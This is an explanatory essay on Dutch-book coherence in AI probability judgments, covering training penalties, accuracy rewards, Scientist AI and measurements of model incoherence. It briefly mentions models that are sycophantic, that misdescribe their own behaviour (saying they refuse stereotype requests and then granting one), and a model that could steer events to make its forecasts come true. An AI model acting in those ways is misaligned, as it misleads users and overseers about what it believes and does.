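Also, the check takes little computation only if someone already knows which combinations of truth and falsehood are possible within each group. Dragonevskiy meets this condition by building the test claims from templates with known logical relations. For claims in ordinary text, or for the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, working out which combinations are possible can be the hard part.

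### A case that pairwise checks miss

Suppose a firm may hire any number of three applicants, Anna, Ben and Carla. Let A, B and C be the claims that Anna, Ben and Carla, respectively, get a job. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in each claim, and 0 in each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C".

The chances for any two applicants are consistent on their own. Anna and Ben, for example, could each have a 50% chance if the firm is certain to hire exactly one of them. But all three applicants can't each have a 50% chance if the firm never hires more than one person, because their chances would add up to 150%.

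A bettor can exploit this by selling the agent tickets on A, B and C for $1.50 in total and buying tickets on the three conjunctions for nothing.

| Applicants hired | Bettor pays on A, B and C | Bettor collects on conjunctions | Profit, including the $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1.50 |
| 1 | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | $1.50 |

The bettor gains at least 50 cents on six tickets, or about 8 cents per ticket. The nearest coherent credences are 5/12 for each applicant and 1/12 for each pair, so every credence has to move by 1/12.

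The case involves three applicants, but Dragonevskiy's count includes every claim traded, so only a bettor at level 6 can exploit the error. Removing any one of the six claims makes the other five coherent. Without "A and B", for instance, the rest are consistent with the firm being equally likely to hire Carla alone or Anna and Ben together. If everyone already knew that the firm had only one job to offer, three tickets would be enough to exploit it, and the profit per ticket would double. The level needed to exploit an error therefore depends on which logical facts the bettor can take for granted.

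### Does passing a low level mean anything?

An agent that is safe from small groups of bets can still lose heavily to larger ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a single job and the agent gives each of them a credence of 0.1 of getting it. The agent will then pay $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if a particular applicant is hired. A bettor who can sell it tickets on only ten applicants collects $1 and may have to pay out $1, so a profit isn't guaranteed. But a bettor who can sell it tickets on all 1,000 collects $100 and pays out at most $1.

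An agent that passes only a low level still avoids the mistakes that are easiest to find and hardest to excuse. Even a level-2 bettor can exploit the 0.6/0.6 agent, for example. Dragonevskiy points out that moving to the nearest credences that pass a given level also improves the total Brier score in every possible case, for the same reason that a limited reasoner gains by repairing only the inconsistencies it understands.

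### Who chooses the exploiters?

Every agent can resist some bettors but not others, so the standard means little until it specifies which bettors an agent must resist. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly for mathematical convenience. They note that a stricter time limit on the traders would produce agents that run faster but learn less.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in their setting, an agent cannot resist all bettors with the same computing power as itself. If the agent runs within some time limit, a hypothesis with a similar limit can run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent won't choose, and predict the highest possible reward. The agent will then repeatedly reject the hypothesis without ever testing it, which breaks the second condition. So the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it has to handle, though the ratio between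 the two can grow arbitrarily slowly. "Comparable limits" must therefore mean slightly tighter limits for the exploiters. A deployed AI system has no assurance that its exploiters are limited in this way, since the people betting against it may have a stronger model.

The bettors' knowledge matters as much as how fast they can think. Dragonevskiy's bettors use only logic, and he concedes that they can't exploit a coherent flat-earther, who is certain that the earth is flat and of everything that follows from it. The traders in logical induction also see which sentences turn out to be theorems, so they can profit from an agent that is regularly wrong about mathematics even if its credences fit together. An agent can resist these traders only by learning which mathematical claims are true, and it would also have to learn the shape of the earth to resist bettors who know it.

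## The view that training should penalise incoherence directly

A developer can train a model using the methods a bettor would use to find flaws in its credences. After each batch of questions, the developer works out how much a bettor could win from the model's answers and adds that amount to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Advocates argue that ordinary training misses incoherence because it scores one answer at a time, and that a suitable penalty can catch every incoherence among the questions asked, even if nobody knows the right answers.

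### Why score answers together?

Suppose one user asks a chatbot, "MSG is safe and just adds flavor, right?" and another asks whether MSG is harmful. If the chatbot says yes to both, each user may be satisfied, and neither conversation shows a problem on its own. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that many failures of language models lie in how their answers relate to each other. Standard training rewards each answer separately and adds up the rewards. The paper proposes also using a consistency function, φ, that scores several questions and answers together. For example, φ might be 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they conflict.

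A developer can use φ in several ways:

- **A hard constraint** allows only models that are fully consistent and picks the one that does best on the usual objective. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, so developers usually apply it when the model answers, by discarding answers that conflict.
- **A soft penalty** adds λ times the consistency score to the usual objective, where λ sets how much consistency counts.
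- **Posterior regularisation** finds the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's current one and moves the model towards it. In practice, developers often sample many answers, keep the consistent ones and train the model on those.

The last method shows why training for consistency needs to be combined with another objective. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the user 80% of the time, whether the user suggests that MSG is safe or that it is harmful. The chatbot will answer "safe" to both versions of the question in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and "harmful" to both in another 16%. If the developer keeps only the consistent pairs, the chatbot will learn to say "safe" half the time and "harmful" half the time.

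A grader who knew the facts could have fixed the original problem by marking one of the two answers wrong. Pres and colleagues accept that scoring answers separately may produce consistency if the training data cover enough cases, but they doubt that developers can find enough data. Their argument is therefore strongest for questions that nobody can grade, or for which the reward depends partly on pleasing the user.

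### A complete check without right answers

Andrews proposes a penalty based on de Finetti's theorem, which says that credences are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Any Dutch book therefore reveals incoherence. If there is none, some probability distribution matches all the credences, so no further test of those same credences could find them incoherent.

Checking only selected rules doesn't provide this guarantee. The agent that gave each of three job applicants a 50% chance of being hired, and no chance that any two would both be hired, would pass any check limited to two applicants at a time. Andrews's penalty is calculated from all six credences together, and it shows that someone betting against the agent could make a sure profit of 1/12 per unit staked.

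The method has four steps:

1. List some possible cases and build claims from them. If it can rain or stay dry in Boston and in New York, there are four cases, and "it rains in Boston but not in New York" is true in one of them. The developer knows how the claims are related because the developer built them.
2. Ask the model for the probability of each claim in a separate session. *Dutch Books for Language Models* does this to imitate users who each ask one question. A model that saw all the claims together could make the numbers add up on the spot.
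3. Solve the linear program for the arbitrage profit.
4. Multiply the profit by λ, add it to the usual loss, and adjust the model to reduce the total.

For credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, the profit is 0.10, so a λ of 0.3 adds 0.03 to the loss. Calculating this penalty doesn't require knowing whether A is true, so a developer can penalise incoherent forecasts about events ten years away before anyone can score them for accuracy. Answers are also easy to collect, since a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. Andrews suggests having a second model write new sets of questions based on where the first did badly. Andrews also proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices.

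The guarantee covers only the claims the model was asked about. Adding a claim to the set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a model with no penalty on 14 claims may still be exploitable when a 15th is added.

### How the penalty changes credences

Training uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as each credence increases. For this penalty, the gradient is the bettor's best set of stakes with the signs reversed.

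To see why, write the arbitrage profit as

L(p) = max over b of [minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢMᵢⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ],

where the stakes bᵢ have a total size of at most 1. Let b\* be the best stakes against credences p. If the credences change to p′, the bettor can keep the same stakes and still guarantee L(p) − Σᵢ b\*ᵢ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ). The best stakes against p′ must do at least as well, so

L(p′) ≥ L(p) − Σᵢ b\*ᵢ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ).

The right-hand side is a flat surface that touches L at p and never rises above L. If only one set of stakes is best at p, then L is smooth there, so this surface must be the tangent to L at p. The slope of L with respect to pᵢ is therefore −b\*ᵢ.

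If the credences are 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each claim, so b\* is (−½, −½) and the gradient is (½, ½). Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 0.1 lowers both credences to 0.55 and halves the bettor's profit to 0.05. The step is the same whether A is true or false.

The penalty also pushes both credences down equally, so a model that gives 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A is pushed towards 0.8 and 0.2. If the model has excellent evidence for the 0.9 and misread the question about not-A, the best repair is instead to keep the 0.9 and lower the 0.3 to 0.1.

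In a larger set of claims, the penalty changes the probabilities of only the claims that the bettor trades. In the stock example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, it changes the probabilities of the three ranges in the bet, but not those of the other 11 claims until a different set of bets becomes the most profitable.

Training adjusts a model's internal weights rather than its credences, so even a penalty that measures the distance to coherence exactly may not lead to the nearest coherent credences, which are the ones with guaranteed accuracy gains. A model might compute each credence from an internal score z by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which makes credences near 0 or 1 hard to move. If each claim had its own score and training took small steps, credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A would end at about 0.84 and 0.16. The more confident credence moves less, whether or not the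 confidence is justified. If A is false, this change worsens the summed Brier score from 1.30 to 1.41, whereas moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.8 and 0.2, would have improved it to 1.28. Real networks share weights between claims, which makes the result even harder to predict.

When a model writes its probabilities as text, the developer can't calculate this gradient directly but can use reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to sets of answers that give a bettor less profit. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour match. In one example, a model says that it will refuse requests to promote stereotypes, then grants one. The developer can hold the description fixed and train the model to refuse, or hold the behaviour fixed and train the model to describe it more accurately.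 The same approach could keep the 0.9 and correct the 0.3, but only if the developer knows which credence to trust.

### Perfect prediction can be incoherent

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that doing this perfectly can make a model incoherent.

Suppose two authors each write half of a collection of text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Their styles also differ: the first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes informally 80% of the time. The correlation between author and style, ρ, is then 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a formal passage has a probability of

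(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

of coming from the first author. A perfect predictor will therefore give the claim 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. In general, the two numbers are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2.

A bettor can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 80 cents by asking formally, and buy one back for 20 cents by asking informally. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bettor keeps 60 cents. Dragonevskiy states the theorem in terms of profit per share, which is 0.6 here. Arbitrage profit is measured per unit of total stake, which is 0.3 because the bettor trades two tickets.

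Within each style, the model is coherent. After a formal question, for instance, it gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.2 to its negation. Training on more text of the same kind won't remove the difference between styles, because the model already predicts that text as well as possible. Making the two answers agree would worsen its predictions. If the model gave the claim 0.5 in both styles, its average logarithmic loss (the usual measure in this kind of training, with natural logarithms) would rise from 0.50 to 0.69.

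How far a coherence penalty moves the model's answers depends on the penalty's weight, λ. With λ = 0.3, total loss is lowest when the answers are about 0.74 and 0.26. The answers become equal only when λ is at least 1.2, and both are then 0.5 whichever author is right.

The theorem covers training on text alone, and developers train chatbots further before release. But networks do learn to recognise authors in this way. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents by authors with conflicting beliefs. Nothing in the documents named the author's type, yet a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

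### Which contexts should agree?

The model in the theorem has made no mistake about the text, because style is good evidence of who is writing and a predictor that ignored it would do worse. Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about a disputed claim, since the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. On this view, the bettor has found two characters who disagree, and their disagreement is no more irrational than one between two people.

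Dragonevskiy replies that chatbot users want answers about the world, and how they choose to phrase a question is no evidence of whether the claim is true. The penalty should therefore apply only across contexts that the developer has declared equivalent in meaning.

This reply works for a question asked in two languages, but other cases are harder. Someone who asks in British English how likely a football match is to end in a draw probably means soccer, where draws are common, while an American probably means American football, where they are rare. The answers should differ because the questions mean different things. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that if a model's probabilities attach to descriptions rather than events, the axioms don't constrain them. Somebody has to decide which descriptions refer to the same event before anyone can check for coherence.

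Andrews's answer is to give the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and check coherence only within that role. He thinks it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles. Within a role, he counts different answers to rewordings of the same question as a violation. This rule seems sensible, but it is Andrews's choice and doesn't follow from de Finetti's theorem.

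One experiment suggests that when rewording a text changes a system's probabilities, the change mostly has little to do with who seems to be writing. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had language models rewrite complaints in the voices of different people, and measured how much a decision system's probabilities for the possible remedies changed. The average difference was 0.021 when the system scored the same text twice, 0.091 between two paraphrases in the same voice, and 0.092 between two in different voices. At least in this setting, a penalty on differences between paraphrases would mostly remove variation that can't be justified as a response to the writer's identity.

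Deciding what should count as evidence is hardest when the user expresses an opinion. A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and a user who is right 60% of the time about such claims says it is true. By Bayes' rule, the model should move to 0.6. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users, as a failure to give the same answer whatever the user believes. Penalising every such difference in answers would also penalise the correct update to 0.6.

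*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) gives evidence that this matters in practice. The researchers told models that either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, favoured an answer different from the model's own. The suggested answer was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looked much less sycophantic. But it adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources. The study did not test a consistency penalty, but a penalty that encouraged models to ignore users' opinions could plausibly have the same side effect.

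*BASIL* (2025) instead compares the model's change of mind with the change that Bayes' rule requires. This is closer to what coherence means, since a coherent agent may have different credences given different evidence. However, it requires an estimate of how reliable the user is, which is usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

A developer can avoid some of these decisions by comparing only answers given in the same context. *Dutch Books for Language Models* added notes such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to questions about a stock. The optimism might have a basis, so the note could reasonably raise the probability of a gain. But if the same note accompanies every question, the probabilities of a gain and of no gain should still add up to 1. A developer can therefore penalise incoherence within one context without deciding whether the note is evidence. However, this would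 not penalise the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 in the theorem, because that gap appears only between contexts.

### Does the penalty only move the difficulty?

Even if a developer chooses the right contexts, Andrews says that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior". A coherent flat-earther, for instance, would incur no penalty. Andrews therefore proposes adding the penalty to other training signals, and Pres and colleagues also warn against using consistency alone.

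Making a model consistent can spread a false belief as easily as a true one. Pres and colleagues imagine teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and say it should then reject every statement that contradicts this. But Meiji's son succeeded him in 1912, so a consistent model would have to reject that fact and others like it.

Pres and colleagues also consider the objection that their approach only replaces one difficult task with another. Instead of specifying good answers, developers have to specify how answers should be related and collect suitable sets of questions. They reply that the new task is easier, because noticing that two answers about MSG conflict takes less knowledge than writing a correct one, and because language models can write related questions and judge whether the answers agree.

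The reply is convincing for claims built from a template but weaker for ordinary text. A model that judges whether two claims mean the same thing may make the same mistakes as the model it is helping to train, and the penalty would then reinforce those mistakes. Suppose the judge treats "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will rain tomorrow morning" as equivalent, and the model correctly gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty would push both away from their correct values, towards 0.25.

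For some claims, such as the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, no judge could supply the relation. A developer can avoid mistaken penalties by enforcing only relations that are certain, such as the one between a claim and its explicit negation, but the penalty will then miss many contradictions on the topics users ask about.

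## The view that training should target the truth and let coherence follow

A coherence penalty doesn't depend on which claims are true. The main rival view is that developers should reward a model only for being close to the truth. Supporters expect coherence to follow as the model improves, and would use coherence tests to check whether it has. These tests work best if the model was never trained on them, since that training may teach it to pass them without improving at anything else.

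### Why perfect scores would bring coherence

Suppose it rains on 30% of the days that look like today, given everything the model knows. If the model gives rain a credence of q, its expected Brier penalty is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and answers are scored by squared error. Because the weather is unpredictable, every answer has an expected error of at least 0.21, and an answer of 0.3 achieves that minimum. By the same calculation, the best credence in dry weather is 0.7. The two credences add up to 1 even though nobody compared them.

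Let p be the true frequencies of several claims given the model's information, and let q be the model's credences in those claims. The expected total penalty exceeds its minimum by ‖q − p‖². The frequencies in p obey the probability axioms, so a model that reaches the minimum on every question is coherent.

The formula also applies to models whose penalty is slightly above the minimum. Since p is coherent, the nearest coherent credences are no further from q than p is, so the squared distance from coherence never exceeds the excess penalty. If a model's excess penalty on A and not-A together is 0.02, its two credences must add up to between 0.8 and 1.2. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy in the same way, because coherent credences can still be far from p.

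Real models don't reach the minimum penalty on every question. Developers can score a model only on questions whose answers they know, and a model with a low average penalty can still make large errors on some of them. If the penalty averages 0.001 above the minimum over 1,000 claims, the model could still be assigning 0.6 to both a claim and its negation in 50 cases.

A model with limited capacity may even score best when it is incoherent. Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of winning an election, and a small model can't distinguish between them, so it has to give each the same probability. If training includes four times as many questions about the favourite as about each rival, the answer with the lowest average penalty is (4 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 6, or about 0.47. The model's credences for the three candidates then add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

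Next-token prediction already trains language models with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, but it scores predictions of text, not of facts. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that real models only partly pass tests of Bayesian prediction. For instance, their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes research in which models learned from such examples in a way that came closer to Bayesian estimation as their capacity grew. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that models trained on artificial texts were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent with further training on automatically generated texts.

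### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer is right. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, which encourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and used this reward:

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

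If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states a confidence of p. With the Brier term alone, the model could get the top reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would bring this problem back, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 at best, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would get 0.

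Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

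| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

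The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence stated in a model's reasoning.

Damani and colleagues then tested coherence, which they had not rewarded. They drew several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 1. On the trained task, the totals clustered around 1. On other tasks they tended to exceed 1, though by less than after ordinary training. So training for accuracy also produced coherence, but mainly on the kind of question the model had trained on.

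### Training on what happened

Forecasting provides outcomes to learn from, but waiting for them would make training very slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) instead used events from 2024 and early 2025, which their model mostly treated as future events. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with short answers, such as a name or place, and kept about 52,000 of the questions.

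The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using Damani's reward plus an extra point for a correct answer. Without that point, guessing on hard questions brought little reward. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earned 0.01 on average, and the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The extra point raised the expected reward to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

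On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times as large. Chandak and colleagues also ran ten consistency checks, designed by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, on questions about events up to 2028. This table gives some of the results on a measure based on betting losses, where lower is better.

| Check | Before training | After training |
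|---|---|---|
| Two claims and their conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A claim and something that follows from it | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| A question and its paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| A question and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Consistency violations fell by 15% overall, but by only 4% on another measure that Chandak and colleagues used. Their main text reports much larger improvements, of 44% and 19%, which don't match their detailed results. Still, most types of violation fell even though training never rewarded consistency.

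The exception is negation, the simplest rule, where violations rose by 46%. Chandak and colleagues don't explain this, but the wording of the training questions could be responsible. Suppose the answer to 60% of the yes-or-no questions in a training set is "no". A model that knows nothing about a bill then gets its best expected score by giving 0.4 to both "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?" If this is the cause, a developer could fix it without a coherence penalty by including every question in both forms, so that half the answers are "yes".

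### Copying a Bayesian teacher

Outcomes are a noisy measure of forecast quality, because chance can make a good forecast turn out wrong or a bad one turn out right. A developer who can calculate the right probabilities can avoid this noise by training the model to copy those probabilities, or the decisions that follow from them.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) did this with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant suggests one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

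*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained to recommend flights. One was trained on the recommendations, including the mistaken ones, of a program that updated its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule. The other was trained on the flights that users actually preferred. The first model agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the second 69%. The original model's rate of agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

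This counts against the view that the truth is always the best training target. In the early rounds, the user's choice depends largely on preferences that the assistant can't yet know, so the true answer is partly random. The teacher's recommendation depends only on what the assistant has seen. The randomness would average out with unlimited examples, but when data is limited, training on a coherent teacher's recommendations can work better than training on the true answers.

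Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal state, and found that the teacher-trained model's beliefs were closer to the program's. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other model.

Qiu concludes that models can carry such reasoning skills over to new domains. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the flight task but varied the evidence. The teacher-trained model's agreement with the program didn't change significantly when they reordered the rounds or made one of the user's choices random, but it fell when they made three choices random. These tests measure how a model learns about one user from a few choices, so they don't show whether its credences in an arbitrary claim and its negation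 would add up to 1.

### Scientist AI

The flight teacher could calculate exact probabilities because it had at most 625 combinations of preferences to consider. Nobody can calculate exact probabilities for everything that people write about, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to approximate them. The design, called Scientist AI, comes largely from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded.

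Their main concern is safety. They worry that models trained to imitate people or please users will acquire goals that nobody intended. Their design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by assigning prior probabilities to different causal models of the world, favouring simpler ones, and updating them on a fixed set of data.

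Before training, "contextualization" separates facts from claims. Measurements, results of computations and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that someone said something. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data contain only the fact that the Society wrote this. The Predictor separately assesses whether the claim is true.

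Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Once the source asserts it, the Predictor should be certain that the source did so, but its credence in the claim should be only 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. This could solve the problem of the two authors who disagree in different styles, since the Predictor could attribute the disagreement to the authors and keep a single credence in the claim.

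Another trained model, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes that bear on a question. If the question is whether a river will flood a town, it might propose heavy rain upstream. Suppose the Predictor gives heavy rain a probability of 0.3, and gives a flood a probability of 0.6 with heavy rain and 0.1 without it. The overall probability of a flood is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. In practice, the system would sample a few such causes and average the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer could propose a sketch of a proof, so a bounded reasoner could improve on its first guess by using more computation. When someone has asserted a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes, which gives the Predictor practice in judging facts as well as speakers.

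Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. A model could learn to do the same if training scored it on events that its own forecasts had influenced. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by fixing the data before training, so later events can enter only the data for a new training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of releasing an answer, and a separate guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

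The design combines training for truth with training for coherence. Its target is a single probability distribution, so a Predictor that reached it would be coherent. But Bengio and colleagues also say that removing inconsistencies drives the training. For example, a direct answer of 0.4 to the flood question would be inconsistent with the 0.25 implied by the Predictor's other answers. Conflicts with the data also count as inconsistencies. Unlike a plain coherence penalty, the objective they require is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. They accept that a real Predictor will never be exactly coherent.

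The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with the guardrail in place. At every training step, this probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training losses, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the paper doesn't prove that R and C are small.

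In one of its illustrations, harming the users of a mental-health chatbot would take 10,000 separate mistakes. If each mistake had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10^−20,000. But one false belief could cause all 10,000, and the chance would then be 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence there is much less reason to expect R to be tiny.

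The case for accuracy also rests on assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation, and that facts about the world usually explain what people say better than facts about speakers alone. From the first assumption, they prove that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. They give requirements for contextualization and for the training objective but no finished method for either. They report no trained Predictor and leave most of the testing to future work.

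### When outcomes are late, missing or disputed

Advocates of a direct penalty say it is most useful where no outcome is available to score, as with forecasts about 2036. To practise ten-year forecasts on events that have already happened, a developer would need a model with no training data from after 2016. Supporters of training on outcomes therefore have to hope that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. The drop in coherence violations on questions about events up to 2028 is only weak evidence for this, since a model can become more coherent about 2028 without becoming more accurate. Even within the four months of Chandak and colleagues' test, forecasts got gradually worse for later months.

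A model also learns little about rare events from outcomes. If an accident has a 0.001 chance of happening this year, a model that assigns it 0.01 overstates the risk tenfold, but its expected Brier penalty is only about 0.00008 higher than that of a model that assigns 0.001. Coherence can help by linking the accident's probability to those of more common events. For example, the accident can't be more probable than any failure that has to come before it.

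Disputed questions raise a different problem. Chandak and colleagues rejected 60% of their candidate questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. This filtering keeps the training data clean, but it also means the model isn't trained on unclear cases. Scoring those cases anyway could be worse. Suppose a grader tends to agree with people, and accepts "MSG is safe" 70% of the time and "MSG is harmful" 70% of the time. A proper scoring rule then rewards the model for predicting the grader's verdicts, so the model scores best by assigning 0.7 to each claim. A coherence check would catch that the two credences add up to 1.4, but it wouldn't show which one to change.

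Scientist AI would treat the grader's verdicts as claims and weigh them against other evidence. This avoids copying the grader, but the Predictor would still need enough evidence to judge how reliable the grader is. Bengio and colleagues accept that even unlimited data would generally give only a probability for some matters, such as what a person intended.

A coherence penalty can extend what a model has learned from outcomes to questions that have none. Suppose outcome training has taught a model to give 0.6 to a ceasefire by June, but it still gives 0.4 to a ceasefire by December. The probability for December can't be lower than the one for June. An ordinary penalty would push both towards 0.5 and undo part of what the model had learned. A developer could instead hold the June credence fixed and let the penalty raise the December one to 0.6. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement,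 in which beliefs learned from past data shape predictions about the future, but training on those predictions can't change the beliefs. They want to stop the consequences of an answer from influencing what the model believes, but the same arrangement would also protect credences tested against outcomes from untested ones.

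## How incoherent current models are, and whether incoherence reveals error

A coherence penalty helps little if models are already nearly coherent, or if their incoherence is unrelated to their mistakes. Several groups tested for both in 2026, and their results vary widely with the model and with how they asked the questions.

### Fifteen models and the same stocks

In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar asked 15 models about a stock's return on the next trading day. The models saw the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The researchers split the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events (2⁴ − 2, which leaves out the impossible event and the certain one), such as "any rise" or "a fall of more than one standard deviation".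 The researchers asked each question in a separate session. The test covered 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025.

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell in between. Arbitrage profit equals the largest change that any single credence needs for the set to be coherent. This change averaged only 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B. Mistral Small's average was about 20 points, the same change needed by an agent that gives a probability of 0.7 to both a claim and its negation.

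GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, which let a bettor gain 0.011, were unusually incoherent for that model. A bettor could gain at least 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days, but at least 0.001 on 48. Rounding could produce a gain of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain most of these small violations.

Small incoherences are also nearly harmless. Repairing them cannot guarantee an improvement in the Brier score, averaged over the claims, larger than the square of the arbitrage profit. At a profit of 0.002, that limit is 0.000004. At a profit of 0.199 on 14 claims, the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04, which is worth having. On these questions, a penalty for incoherence would have corrected almost nothing in the best model and a good deal in the worst.

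### Why the answers to separate questions clash

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the test for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Asking each question five times and averaging the answers reduced incoherence only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The model gave 14 mostly stable answers that were slightly inconsistent with one another, unlike the sampler, which draws new examples for each question.

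Putting all 14 questions in one prompt reduced incoherence to about the level rounding would cause. A model that sees the whole list can choose probabilities for the four ranges and find the other ten by addition. In separate sessions, it has to estimate "any rise" without seeing the probabilities it gave to a small rise and a large one. Asking about a claim and its negation together also reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently do the arithmetic when related questions are in the same prompt, but this isn't evidence that its forecasts are better.

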